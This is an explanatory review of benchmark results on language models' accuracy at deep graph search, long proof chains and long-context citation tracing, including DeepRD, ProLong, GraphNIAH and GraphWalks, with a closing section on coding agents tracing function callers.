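The generator first builds the correct path and several wrong branches of about the same length. It then attaches more nodes, undoing any addition that would reduce the lookahead, and shuffles the node numbers. Finally, it discards every graph with more than one path from start to target. This makes the test stricter than one on dense random graphs, because a model that overlooks one edge can miss the only path.

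The researchers tested two models that do not reason at length before answering, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, and two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek trained from V3. Because of the cost, they ran o3, OpenAI's larger reasoning model, only at lookaheads of 300 and 512. Newer models have since replaced all five.

### The fall in accuracy

R1 and o3-mini found nearly every path on the hard problems of NLGraph. On DeepRD, their accuracy dropped abruptly at a lookahead of roughly 100 to 200, and eventually fell to zero. The drop came at smaller lookaheads when the start node had many branches. GPT-4o and V3 failed at smaller lookaheads than R1 and o3-mini did. At lookaheads of 300 and 512, o3 found 10% of the paths in graphs with two branches and none in graphs with more.

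With only ten graphs per combination, a score of 50% could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 20% to 80%, so the results show only roughly at what depth accuracy falls. They leave little doubt that it does fall, because every model dropped to zero or close to it at every number of branches.

The models did better on chain graphs, which require no search, than on graphs with two branches, but accuracy still fell on long chains. When the prompt listed a chain's edges in the order they appear along the path, however, all the models were almost perfect. The path and the number of edges were the same, but the next edge now came right after the current one, whereas in a shuffled list it could be anywhere among hundreds of pairs. The main difficulty with long chains is therefore finding the next edge, which was also hard for small transformers trained from scratch.

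### Whether the models ran out of room

A model can also fail on a long problem because its answer does not fit into the number of tokens it may write. Researchers argued over this possibility in June 2025, after *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) reported that the accuracy of the reasoning models Claude 3.7 Sonnet, R1 and o3-mini fell to nearly zero on puzzles beyond a certain size. As the puzzles approached that size, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they were far from their token limits. One of the four puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which moving a stack of n disks from one peg to another takes at least 2^n − 1 moves.

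Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the test had measured output length. At about ten tokens per move, a solution for 13 disks takes some 82,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 that Claude and R1 could write. In a small trial, several models solved the 15-disk puzzle with high accuracy when they could write a program that prints the moves. Lawsen also pointed out that the larger versions of another puzzle, a river crossing, have no solution.

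Token limits explain only part of the collapse. Eight disks take 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens, yet most models had failed before nine disks. In a revised version, Lawsen concedes that this length is well below the limits and suggests that the models decide to stop early. One model had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) tested puzzles of up to eight disks with a budget of 30,000 tokens, and again the token limit was not the main constraint.

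DeepRD is a better test of this question because its answers grow only in proportion to the path. R1 and o3-mini rarely reached their token limits, according to the field in each response that records why the model stopped. Their token use rose up to medium lookaheads and then declined as the graphs became harder. (GPT-4o and V3 did reach their limits at many lookaheads, so their failures are harder to interpret.)

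The decline in token use does not show whether the models stopped early when they could have continued. They do not avoid long outputs in general, because they wrote out very long paths when the edges were listed in walking order and the next edge was easy to find. They might still stop a long *search* that they could have continued, and the total number of tokens cannot settle that. R1's written reasoning offers more direct evidence.

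### What R1 wrote before it failed

Rameshkumar and colleagues read R1's reasoning on graphs with three branches and a lookahead of at least 300. They sampled 20 cases where R1 wrongly answered that no path exists and 20 where it gave a wrong path. Some traces contained more than one kind of error.

| Error in the reasoning | "No path" answers | Wrong paths |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a needed edge partway through the search | 15 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
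| Missed an edge leaving the start | 5 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Used an edge that does not exist | 2 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

In a typical "no path" case, R1 missed an edge on the correct path and abandoned that branch. It then searched a wrong branch without further mistakes and concluded that the target was unreachable. In one trace, R1 looked for edges that begin with 860, considered (860, 227) and decided it was not in the list. Most of the wrong paths contained an invented edge, and in 11 of the 20 cases R1 both missed a real edge and made one up.

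These errors are failed lookups, so a reluctance to search cannot be the whole explanation. The sample is small and comes from one model, because OpenAI does not release the full reasoning of o3 or o3-mini. Rameshkumar and colleagues compare the pattern to propagation error, a term Dziri, Lu and colleagues used in *Faith and Fate* (2023), an early study of how transformers handle problems with many steps. In a propagation error, an early step is wrong and the later steps follow correctly from it. Dziri and colleagues found that such errors helped explain why fewer answers were fully correct on deeper problems.

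### How small errors add up

In the simplest account of failure on long chains, each step succeeds independently with probability p. All k steps then succeed with probability p^k, which is about 0.37 for 100 steps at 99% each. The table gives the number of steps at which the success rate for the whole chain falls to each of three levels.

| Success rate per step | Whole chain 90% | Whole chain 50% | Whole chain 10% |
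|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 steps | 69 steps | 229 steps |
| 99.9% | 105 steps | 693 steps | 2,301 steps |
| 99.99% | 1,054 steps | 6,931 steps | 23,025 steps |

If a model's errors become ten times rarer, it can handle chains about ten times as long. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% makes little difference on a short test, but it moves the chain length at which the model fails from dozens of steps to hundreds.

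Independent errors also produce a gradual decline. Whatever the value of p, the length must grow 22-fold for the success rate to fall from 90% to 10%. A model that solved 90% of the graphs at a lookahead of 50 would still solve 10% at about 1,090, which is beyond the largest lookahead in DeepRD. The models reached zero much sooner, so independent errors with a fixed rate do not fit the results.

Accuracy would fall more steeply if each step became less reliable as the graph grew. Each step requires finding one edge in a list that gets longer with the lookahead. Suppose the error rate per step is proportional to the number of edges, and the numbers of edges and steps are both proportional to the lookahead k. The chance of a perfect search is then roughly exp(−ck²) for some constant c. It falls from 90% to 10% over less than a fivefold increase in lookahead, which is closer to the abrupt drop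 in DeepRD. This is only one possible explanation, and ten graphs per setting are too few to test the exact shape of the decline.

R1's errors on much shorter paths also grow faster than the simple formula predicts. In *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models a list of equalities between variables and asked whether two of the variables were equal. This is undirected reachability, with variables as nodes and equalities as edges. With 144 variables, R1's error rate rose from about 0.04% for pairs three hops apart to about 0.78% for pairs seven hops apart. If errors were independent and equally likely at each hop, the rate would have risen only to about 0.09%. Zheng and colleagues attribute the growth to errors that multiply along the chain, but when errors are rare, this would make the error rate grow only roughly in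 proportion to the chain's length. Longer paths may also require R1 to examine more edges per hop.

Lawsen objects to the p^k argument in general because it assumes a model can't adapt or recover. If a model caught and repaired nine out of ten errors, its success rate over 100 steps would rise from 37% to about 90%. But the kind of error R1 made is hard to repair. A missed edge produces no contradiction later in the search, so R1 would have to check the list again to notice it.

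### The same graphs as proofs in words

The second form of DeepRD replaces the node numbers with invented words for properties, such as "movo" and "retil", and turns each edge into a sentence in one of eight patterns. The model is given that a person has one of these properties and must name the next step toward proving that the person has another.

On the worded prompts, accuracy collapsed at a lookahead of about 16 to 32, earlier than on edge lists. The worded prompts are also much longer, and the model has to extract each edge from a sentence, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of language. Chance accuracy also differs, from close to zero for a full path to 1/B for the next step, where B is the number of branches.

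On the worded problems with B branches, the models' scores settled near 1/B, about 50% for two branches and 25% for four. At lookaheads of 300 and 512, even o3 did no better than chance, although it wrote a great deal. GPT-4o appeared best on the hard problems, but its answers averaged fewer than ten tokens, and Rameshkumar and colleagues suspect that it guessed more often.

A long written proof can be misleading. In published answers to the same problem, V3 gave a 29-step proof and R1 gave a chain with a different first step, each presented as reaching the goal. The graph has only one path from start to goal, so at least one of these arguments is wrong.

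The researchers also tested the models on mathematical proofs from the NaturalProofs collection. They altered one line, for example by replacing "irrational" with "rational", and asked the models to find the error. Accuracy fell sharply as the proofs got longer, but it also fell on unaltered proofs, where the correct answer was "no error". The collection is noisy, so some of the unaltered proofs may contain real errors, which makes this test weaker evidence than the one on generated graphs.

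### Larger pieces of real networks

A search can also become harder because there are more nodes to track, even if none is far away. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) test this in *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems* with GrAlgoBench, a set of 2,700 graphs of 8 to 160 nodes taken from real networks such as street maps, flight routes and Wikipedia links. Its nine tasks include counting the nodes within k hops of a given node, finding a graph's diameter, and finding the set of edges with the lowest total weight that connects all the nodes (a minimum spanning tree).

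Each problem's score is a majority vote over eight attempts, or four for some models. Averaged over all the tasks, the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B scored 97% on graphs of 31 to 50 nodes, 86% on 51 to 80, 58% on 81 to 120 and 45% on 121 to 160. No model scored higher than 45% at the largest size, though some reached 50% or more when one correct attempt was enough.

Distance alone cannot explain these failures. In a sample problem from the k-hop task, the model has to count the streets three hops from a given street in London, which requires an exhaustive search of the neighborhood. The same models could solve the task almost perfectly by writing and running a program. The table gives majority-vote accuracy on the k-hop task, in percent.

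| Model | 81–120 nodes, in text | 81–120 nodes, with code | 121–160 nodes, in text | 121–160 nodes, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 20.0 | 96.0 | 10.0 | 96.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.0 | 100.0 | 33.3 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 53.3 | 100.0 | 13.3 | 100.0 |

The prompt contained the graph, so the models had to copy it correctly into their programs and choose a suitable algorithm. They could evidently do both, but they could not reliably carry out the algorithm themselves in text.

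An analysis of wrong answers supports this reading. Zhang and colleagues had o3-mini label the errors in Qwen3-32B's responses, and human reviewers checked a sample. On the search tasks, 35.3% of the labels were for mistakes in carrying out the algorithm, such as skipping a node or updating a running result incorrectly, and only 5.5% were for choosing a bad algorithm. More than 21% were for misremembering the graph, and 37.7% were for redundant text. Redundancy is not itself a mistake, so these shares are better evidence of what the wrong answers contained than of what caused them.

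Much of the models' text consisted of checks on earlier steps. On every task, fewer than 30% of the checks by QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, found an error. Zhang and colleagues call the checking largely ineffective, but a check may find no error because the step was correct. The share of real errors that the checks caught would be a better measure, but Zhang and colleagues do not report it.

A separate test varied prompt length by giving the nodes longer names while keeping each graph at 80 nodes and 200 edges. On a task that asks for the triangle of linked nodes with the highest total weight, R1's accuracy fell from 100% with 4,000-token prompts to 22% with 64,000-token prompts. Some of this drop may come from the benchmark's limit of 32,768 tokens per response. Unless it abbreviated the names, a model that copied out the edges would reach that limit well before the end of the longest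 prompts.

On much larger graphs, models also struggle to read the graph itself. *Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wang, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 202 graph tasks with up to 10,000 nodes. Average accuracy in text fell from 66.7% at 10 nodes to 10.4% at 10,000. Programs that loaded the graph from a file still got 46.3% right at the largest size, and most of the remaining decline was due to time and memory limits. When the graph was in the prompt, the models extracted it correctly only 54.5% of the time on average. All the models were open-weight except o4-mini.

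### How deep real graphs and proofs are

Real problems may rarely be as deep as the DeepRD problems on which reasoning models' performance collapsed. Rameshkumar and colleagues measured the lookahead between pairs of nodes in real networks, including knowledge graphs and citation networks, using a random sample of start nodes for the largest ones. A lookahead of 100 was at the 99th percentile both in ogbl-wikikg2, a large knowledge graph, and in a pool of 24 other networks, so the vast majority of pairs fall within the range in which reasoning models succeeded.

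One exception is counting the asteroids discovered between two given ones, which takes 177 hops in Wikidata5M, a knowledge graph based on Wikidata. Branching varies even more. The 75th percentile is seven branches, but some nodes have thousands, far more than the 16 tested in DeepRD.

The survey treats every pair of nodes as a possible question, while people mostly ask about things they have some reason to connect. It also leaves out the size of the network. A lookahead of five may be shallow, but a graph with millions of nodes would not fit in any current prompt. The estimate therefore applies best to systems that first retrieve a small, relevant part of the network.

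For mathematical proofs, the researchers used the number of lines to approximate lookahead. They reasoned that a mathematician can always derive more true but useless statements, so wrong branches never run out. Half of the proofs in NaturalProofs have up to 16 lines and three-quarters have up to 32, which is the range where accuracy collapsed on worded proofs. But the subject of a real proof offers clues about which steps are useful. DeepRD removes all such clues by using invented words, so a failure there at a lookahead of 32 does not imply a failure on a 32-line proof.

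### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published DeepRD results for models from 2026, so it is unknown where their accuracy would fall. The most similar tests differ from DeepRD in important ways.

Reasoning models make few errors on short paths. Zheng and colleagues tested models on graphs of up to 144 variables with many edge densities. Even at the hardest density, GPT-5 mini and the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 got only about 1% of the questions wrong, compared with about 3.4% for R1. Reasoning models made the most errors on sparse graphs, which have the longest paths. Without reasoning, V3.2 was wrong on about 58% of pairs two hops apart and 85% of pairs three hops apart. All these pairs are connected, so it must have answered "no" to most of them.

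*Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026) presents a harder test, called ProLong. The model must decide whether a statement follows from a set of facts and rules written in the programming language Prolog. In one example, an employee may use a system if the employee has approval and has completed security training, and approval depends on two further conditions. Each conclusion has only one rule, so there are no wrong branches to explore, but a rule may have several conditions, and the model must establish all of them.

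Depth in ProLong is the length of the longest chain of rules in the proof, and it is a poor measure of the total work. At depth 10, the median problem has 95 rules and 268 facts. At depth 22, it has about 2,400 rules and 6,400 facts, and the proof requires all of them. Solving a depth-22 problem is therefore a much larger task than following a 22-hop path.

Half of the statements are provable, so guessing scores 50%. Most of the eight models fell close to that level beyond depth 10. GPT-5.5 did best, with high accuracy up to depth 16 and 67% at depth 20. Claude Opus 4.7 nearly matched it through depth 12, then fell steeply, to near chance at depth 22.

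Al-Negheimish and colleagues asked questions of different depths about the same programs to separate the effect of depth from that of prompt length. The table shows the average accuracy of four open-weight models, in percent.

| Depth | Length of original programs, in tokens | Accuracy on original programs | Accuracy on shared programs of about 2,600 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 133 | 99 | 86 |
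| 4 | 351 | 98 | 77 |
| 8 | 1,329 | 84 | 75 |
| 10 | 2,543 | 70 | 68 |

At depth 0, the model applies no rules and only has to check whether the program contains a fact. Lengthening the program lowered accuracy on this lookup by 13 points. Increasing the depth from 0 to 10 in a program of fixed length lowered accuracy by about another 17 points. These results fit the idea that long chains fail partly because each step has to search a longer list.

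Models more often answered that the statement was unprovable on the deepest problems. Tran and Saparov also observed this bias toward "no" in several 2026 models. At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected 97 of the 100 provable statements. It correctly rejected 91 of the unprovable ones, but identified the missing fact in only 11% of those cases. GPT-5.5 rejected 84 unprovable statements and named the missing fact for 34 of them, judging by OpenAI's summaries of its reasoning.

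ProLong also bears on the dispute over token limits. The Qwen3.5 models often used up their 82,000 tokens before answering, even at depth 10. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro could write up to 64,000 tokens but averaged fewer than 20,000 at every depth. The median program at depth 22 is about 62,000 tokens long, so a 20,000-token response could not copy it out once. On the deepest problems, these three models were therefore not checking every fact in writing, although they had many tokens left.

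## Real graphs inside long documents

In ProLong, accuracy fell as the program got longer, even when models only had to say whether the program contained a certain fact. Lookups are harder still in ordinary documents, where the links are not listed together.

Suppose a prompt contains the reference lists of several hundred papers in random order. Papers A and D both cite paper C, so a two-hop path connects A and D if the model may follow citations in either direction. The first hop, from A to C, is easy because C appears in A's reference list. The second, from C to D, is harder because C's own list contains only the papers that C cites. The model has to search the whole prompt for every other reference list that mentions C and check which paper each list belongs to.

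### Tests with only one possible next step

The usual test of long prompts, needle-in-a-haystack, hides one fact (the needle) in unrelated text and checks whether the model can retrieve it. Later versions hide several facts that the model has to combine. RULER, from 2024, includes a variable-tracking task that scatters assignments such as X1 = 12345, X2 = X1 and X3 = X2 through the prompt. The model has to name every variable with the value 12345. BABILong, also from 2024, scatters the sentences of a short story through the text of books.

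These tasks take several hops, but as Tran and Saparov point out, each step determines the next. The model may overlook a sentence, but it never has to choose between routes. Of the ten earlier needle tests they compare, only NeedleBench requires a search among possible paths. A high score on the other nine is evidence that a model can find scattered facts and sometimes join them, but not that it can search.

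### How GraphNIAH builds a question

GraphNIAH, their own benchmark, hides a graph that the model has to search. The graphs come from Semantic Scholar, a database of scientific papers, and contain only papers published since April 2026, after the tested models' cutoff dates. A program builds each question as follows:

1. It picks a line of 3k − 2 papers linked by citations, where k is the number of papers on the path from start to target. The middle stretch is the true path. The two outer stretches are false trails of the same length.
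2. It attaches more real papers one at a time until the component has between 100 and 250 papers. It rejects any paper that would create a second route.
3. It builds at least one more component in the same way. In a "no" question, the target is in this other component. "Yes" questions also come with a second component, so the two kinds differ only in where the target is.
4. It writes out each paper that cites others as a title, authors and references, and shuffles these entries with unrelated text, normally up to a limit of 200,000 tokens.

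Chance level is 50% for yes/no questions, 25% for multiple-choice questions with four options, and about 0.7% for counting questions. Most experiments mix the three types at random, which gives a chance level of 25%.

This construction gives deeper questions fewer side branches. At k = 4, the line has only ten papers, but at k = 32 it has 94, so a component of 100 papers has almost no other branches. A fall in accuracy with depth is therefore unlikely to come from extra branching.

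### Accuracy on longer paths

Tran and Saparov tested eight models at depths of 4, 8, 16 and 32 papers, or paths of 3, 7, 15 and 31 hops. GPT-5.6 Sol is the flagship of its family and Luna is the cheapest. The table gives accuracy in percent on 100 questions per depth, with all three question types combined. The last column includes the models' reasoning.

| Model | 3 hops | 7 hops | 15 hops | 31 hops | Average tokens written |
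|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87 | 83 | 87 | 59 | 19,412 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71 | 62 | 57 | 52 | 4,643 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not run | 75 | 56 | 54 | 1,340 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 75 | 56 | 47 | 41 | 10,411 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 65 | 48 | 42 | 38 | 15,729 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 65 | 45 | 40 | 37 | 14,844 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 63 | 42 | 37 | 39 | 16,388 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66 | 39 | 37 | 34 | 716 |

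Accuracy fell for every model, though Gemini 3.8 Flash held steady until 31 hops. These paths are short compared with those o3-mini and R1 found in the edge lists of the Deep Reasoning Dataset.

The weakest four models level off at 34% to 42%, which looks well above chance. But all 34 of Luna's correct answers at 31 hops were either "no" answers about unconnected pairs (22) or multiple-choice answers (12). It got all 31 counting questions wrong and recognized none of the 21 connected pairs.

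### The drift toward "no"

Splitting the yes/no questions by their correct answer shows what happened. The table gives the percentage of each kind that the models got right.

| Model | Connected, 3 hops | Connected, 7 hops | Connected, 15 hops | Connected, 31 hops | Unconnected, all depths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100 | 100 | 90 | 100 | 74 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 79 | 35 | 33 | 100 |
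| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100 | 64 | 35 | 19 | 99 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not run | 93 | 15 | 5 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 88 | 43 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 88 | 21 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 76 | 14 | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 88 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 99 |

Each figure for connected pairs comes from only 14 to 21 questions, so a score of zero out of 20 is compatible with a true accuracy of up to about 16%. The overall pattern is still clear. At 15 hops and beyond, the GPT-5.6 and Qwen models answered "no" to almost everything, so their near-perfect scores on unconnected pairs are not evidence that they completed a search.

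This drift need not be a separate bias, because it is what one would expect from a model that gives up early and then makes its best guess. Suppose half the pairs are connected and a model has searched a fraction f of the start paper's component without finding the target. If the target is equally likely to be anywhere in the component, the chance that it is there after all is

(1 − f)/(2 − f).

If two documents are as likely to be linked as not, and a model searches 30% of the first one's component without finding the second, the probability that they are linked falls to about 41%. "No" is then the better guess, as it is after a failed search of even a small part of the component. But a user who asks whether the documents are linked can't tell such a guess from the result of a full search.

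Gemini 3.8 Flash made the opposite error. At 31 hops, it recognized all 21 connected pairs but correctly rejected only 8 of the 22 unconnected ones.

Tran and Saparov also tested whether models respond differently when a negative answer is available. They added a fifth option to the multiple-choice questions, "None of these targets is reachable from the source", and changed nothing else. One of the other four targets was still reachable, so the new option was always wrong.

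| Model | Accuracy with four options | Accuracy with the fifth option | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 68% | 14% | 639 | 306 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 72% | 15% | 19,620 | 10,955 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97% | 97% | 5,272 | 5,703 |

Luna and Qwen chose the new option on about 85 of 100 questions and wrote roughly half as much. Since the graphs and correct answers had not changed, this is good evidence that the two models search less when they can answer "none".

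The experiment also casts doubt on the original multiple-choice scores. With the fifth option, Luna kept 14 of its correct answers and lost 54. Those 54 make up 63% of the 86 questions it got wrong with the fifth option, so its original score on these questions was far above the 25% expected from blind guessing. Luna wrote twice as much when it had to pick a paper, so it may have searched longer. It may also have picked the paper whose title seemed closest in subject, because papers linked by citations tend to share a subject. The instructions forbid such guesses, but Tran and Saparov acknowledge that models may make them anyway.

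### Counting reachable papers

When asked to count the reachable papers, a model cannot guess the answer from the papers' subjects or default to "no". Luna and the three Qwen models each answered 265 counting questions across the depth and component-size experiments and got every one wrong. The other four models' accuracy fell as the component grew.

| Model | 100 papers | 150 papers | 200 papers | 250 papers |
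|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 79 | 55 | 50 | 25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71 | 25 | 20 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 52 | 16 | 17 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31 | 8 | 0 | 2.5 |

Sol's first two scores come from only seven and eight questions. Path length had no consistent effect on counting, which requires an exhaustive search at any path length.

Exact counts are a severe test because missing a single link makes the answer wrong. If each link had an independent chance of being found, Gemini 3.8 Flash's 79% on 100 papers would mean it found about 99.8% of the links, and its 25% on 250 papers would mean about 99.4%. In a separate set of 100 counting questions, 64% of its answers were within 10% of the true number. It gave no number in 18% of cases, so some of its failures were not miscounts.

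In the same set, the weaker models gave counts that were far too low. Luna's typical answer was 30% of the true count, and the smallest Qwen model's was 16%. This is consistent with the models stopping early, but overlooking links could produce the same result. Each component is a tree, so a model that overlooks one link near the start can miss dozens of papers beyond it.

Tran and Saparov conclude that models often stop before they reach the answer. Luna's short responses support this. They averaged about 700 tokens, which left little room to write out the titles of even 100 papers. The Qwen models wrote more than 20 times as much and did little better, so writing more does not guarantee a successful search. Reading the models' reasoning systematically, as Rameshkumar and colleagues did for R1, could show whether the models abandoned searches that were going well or lost the path by overlooking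 a link.

### Prompt length, filler and reasoning effort

Neither model's accuracy changed by a statistically significant amount as prompts grew longer. Luna scored 38% with 200,000-token prompts, 44% with 500,000 and 40% with 922,000. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 71%, 64% and 60% at the same lengths. The two longer settings had only 50 questions each, so a real drop of ten points could easily have gone undetected.

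The kind of filler made no clear difference either. Accuracy ranged from 41% to 50% for Luna, 38% to 46% for the smallest Qwen model, and 72% to 88% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, as the filler changed between program code, essays, books, Wikipedia passages and further groups of papers. The result for the further groups of papers is the most surprising, because they more than tripled the number of papers in the prompt. In a report on long prompts, Chroma describes a different result on Latent List, a task in which a model must carry out a fixed number of operations on a Python list. Padding the prompt with list operations that cancel each other out lowered performance more than padding it with print statements. The extra papers in GraphNIAH may do less harm because they never connect to the start, so a model that follows links correctly never needs to read their entries closely.

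The results on reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model reasons, matter more for interpreting the benchmark. Tran and Saparov ran all their main experiments at low effort, then gave three models the same 100 questions at low, medium and high effort.

| Model | Low | Medium | High | Tokens at low | Tokens at high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 39% | 48% | 823 | 6,673 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 71% | 75% | 66% | 23,086 | 37,625 |
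| Qwen3.5 35B | 40% | 39% | 40% | 15,219 | 16,424 |

The paper concludes that more effort does not reliably help. But the effort setting barely changed how much Qwen wrote, so its flat scores are little evidence about the effect of longer reasoning. Luna did write more at high effort, and it gained ten correct answers without losing any. The test did not include Sol, which wrote only about 1,300 tokens per question in the main runs and so may have had the most to gain. The low scores of the GPT-5.6 models therefore don't measure the best they can do.

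### GraphWalks

OpenAI's GraphWalks also requires a graph search in a long prompt, but models score much higher on it. According to Chroma, the prompt contains a directed graph whose nodes are hexadecimal codes, and the model has to perform a breadth-first search. It must return the nodes reachable at a specified depth, according to *Graphwalks BFS <128k* on the tracking site LLM Stats.

The score is F1, which gives partial credit. Precision P is the share of the listed nodes that are correct, recall R is the share of the correct nodes that appear in the list, and

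F1 = 2PR/(P + R).

If a model lists 80 of the 100 nodes in the correct answer and nothing else, its precision is 1, its recall is 0.8 and its F1 is about 0.89. On a GraphNIAH counting question, a model that found the same 80 nodes would answer 80 and score zero.

For prompts under 128,000 tokens, AI Stats, a site that collects developers' published results, lists 77.3% for o3 and 78.3% for GPT-5, both from 2025. GPT-5.2 reached 94% that December and GPT-5.4 scored 93% in March 2026, so little room for improvement remained at this length. For longer prompts, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) gives these F1 scores, in percent:

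| Model | 256,000 tokens | 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1 | 79.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.7 | 77.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9 | 68.1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.7 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 81.3 | 51.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 76.9 | 71.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 73.7 | 45.4 |

Claude Mythos 5 is the version of Claude Fable 5 with looser safeguards, so its score is also the best guide to Fable 5.

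Every model did worse on GraphWalks at a million tokens, and Luna lost 30 points. But on GraphNIAH, Luna's accuracy hardly changed between 200,000 and 922,000 tokens. This is probably because GraphWalks fills a longer prompt with a larger graph, while GraphNIAH adds mostly irrelevant text around a graph of the same size. If so, accuracy depends more on the number of edges a model must consider than on the length of the text.

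Developers have since turned to other long-context tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports only MRCR, in which a model must find the right one of eight similar items in a long conversation. Astra scored 96.3% on prompts of 512,000 to 1 million tokens, compared with 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. MRCR doesn't require following a chain of links, so the gain may not carry over to path questions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 lists ProgramBench as the only long-context test.

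### Why the two benchmarks give such different results

Luna scored 81.3% on GraphWalks with 256,000 tokens. On GraphNIAH, with prompts of at most 200,000 tokens, it classified every connected pair 15 or more hops apart as unconnected. Neither longer prompts nor a difference between models can explain the contrast, because the GraphNIAH prompts were shorter and both results are Luna's. Claude Mythos 5, which scored highest on GraphWalks, was not tested on GraphNIAH.

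The form of the question probably accounts for much of the gap. A GraphWalks question states how deep to search, so the stopping point is given. In GraphNIAH, the model has to determine when to stop, and it can always answer "no" to the yes/no questions. Luna did much better on the original multiple-choice questions, which offered no negative answer. Partial credit on GraphWalks widens the gap further, because a search that finds most of the nodes earns a high F1 score. In GraphNIAH, one missed link can turn a correct "yes" into a "no" or make a count wrong.

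The links are also easier to find in GraphWalks, where the prompt gives them as edges between codes and the model follows them in one direction. In GraphNIAH, the model has to recognize a paper by its title in other papers' reference lists and follow citations both ways. GPT-5.2's near-perfect scores on small random graphs also came from prompts that stated the edges directly.

The scores also differ in reasoning effort. Anthropic ran Mythos 5 at maximum effort and averaged five trials, according to jc-aiwiki, a site that summarizes the company's system card. OpenAI's tables for GPT-6 Astra give each model's best score at any effort. The GraphNIAH scores come from one attempt per question at low effort. Running GPT-5.6 Sol on GraphNIAH at maximum effort would show how much of the gap comes from effort. Asking it to list all the papers within a stated number of hops, and scoring its answers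 by F1, would show how much comes from the form of the question.

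## Agents that must track dependencies

An agent is a language model that repeatedly calls a tool, such as a file search, reads the result and chooses its next action. An agent facing a path question is rarely given a list of edges. A coding agent that changes a function has to know which other functions reach it through a chain of calls. An agent that builds software has to build each package after all those it depends on, directly or indirectly. In any long task, a step may rely on a result from many steps earlier, and that result may be out of date.

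### One changed function and its callers

Suppose an agent changes `parse_date`, a function that turns text into a date, so that it expects the day before the month. The program contains these calls:

| Function | Its callers |
|---|---|
| `parse_date` | `read_row`, `show_calendar` |
| `read_row` | `import_orders`, `import_refunds` |
| `import_orders` | `nightly_job` |
| `import_refunds` | `monthly_report` |

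The agent runs a breadth-first search from each function to its callers to find what the change may affect. Six functions need checking: `read_row` and `show_calendar`, reached in round 1, the two import functions, reached in round 2, and `nightly_job` and `monthly_report`, reached in round 3.

Suppose the agent lists every call correctly except the one from `read_row` to `parse_date`. It has five of the six links, or 83%, but its search finds only `show_calendar`, one of the six affected functions. If it had missed the call from `monthly_report` instead, it would have lost only that function. Accuracy on single links can therefore be a poor guide to how many of the affected functions the agent will find.

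The direction of the search also matters, because a function's own text shows what it calls, but its callers may be anywhere in the program. A text search for the function's name finds many of them but can miss indirect calls, as can more careful analysis of the source. *Change Impact Recommendation for JavaScript* (2026) lists callbacks (functions handed to other code to run later), events, asynchronous messages and shared data as dependencies that are often hard or impossible to infer precisely without running the program.

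### Finding the links

In *An Execution-Verified Multi-Language Benchmark for Code Semantic Reasoning*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave ten models short programs in Python, JavaScript and Java and asked which functions call which. They built the answer key by running each program and recording its calls, so every link in the key is a call that occurred. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 81.9% of the links on average, and 65.8% of the links it listed were in the key. If it found each link independently with 81.9% probability, it would recover all of a three-link chain about 55% of the time.

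The precision figure probably understates performance on change analysis because the answer key covers only one run. A call in a branch that the run did not take counts as an error, although a programmer would want to know about it. Other errors were real, such as choosing the wrong version of a method that several classes define. After training on similar programs, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B's F1 score rose from 46.6% to 71.2%, close to Opus's 72.9%.

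These programs average five or six functions. *ICALL-BENCH* (2026) objects that such tests give the model the relevant code in advance, and instead uses whole compiled programs that average 941 functions.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a higher figure for an easier question in *Effective and Efficient Context Retrieval via Partial Dependency Graph*. Their system has a model read one function, along with its file's import statements, and list the functions it calls. They checked 60 of these steps by hand and found the list fully correct for 93.22% of the functions, which is 55 out of 59, so one case seems to be missing. A sample this small is compatible with a true rate from about 84% to 97%.

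Liu and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to very long functions and to functions with more than ten callees. Only one function in the sample had that many callees, so there is little evidence for a threshold of ten. They also say that tracing callers is far harder for a model than recognizing callees, but they cite earlier work for this and did not test it. Their figure is therefore weak evidence about the `parse_date` example, which depends entirely on finding callers.

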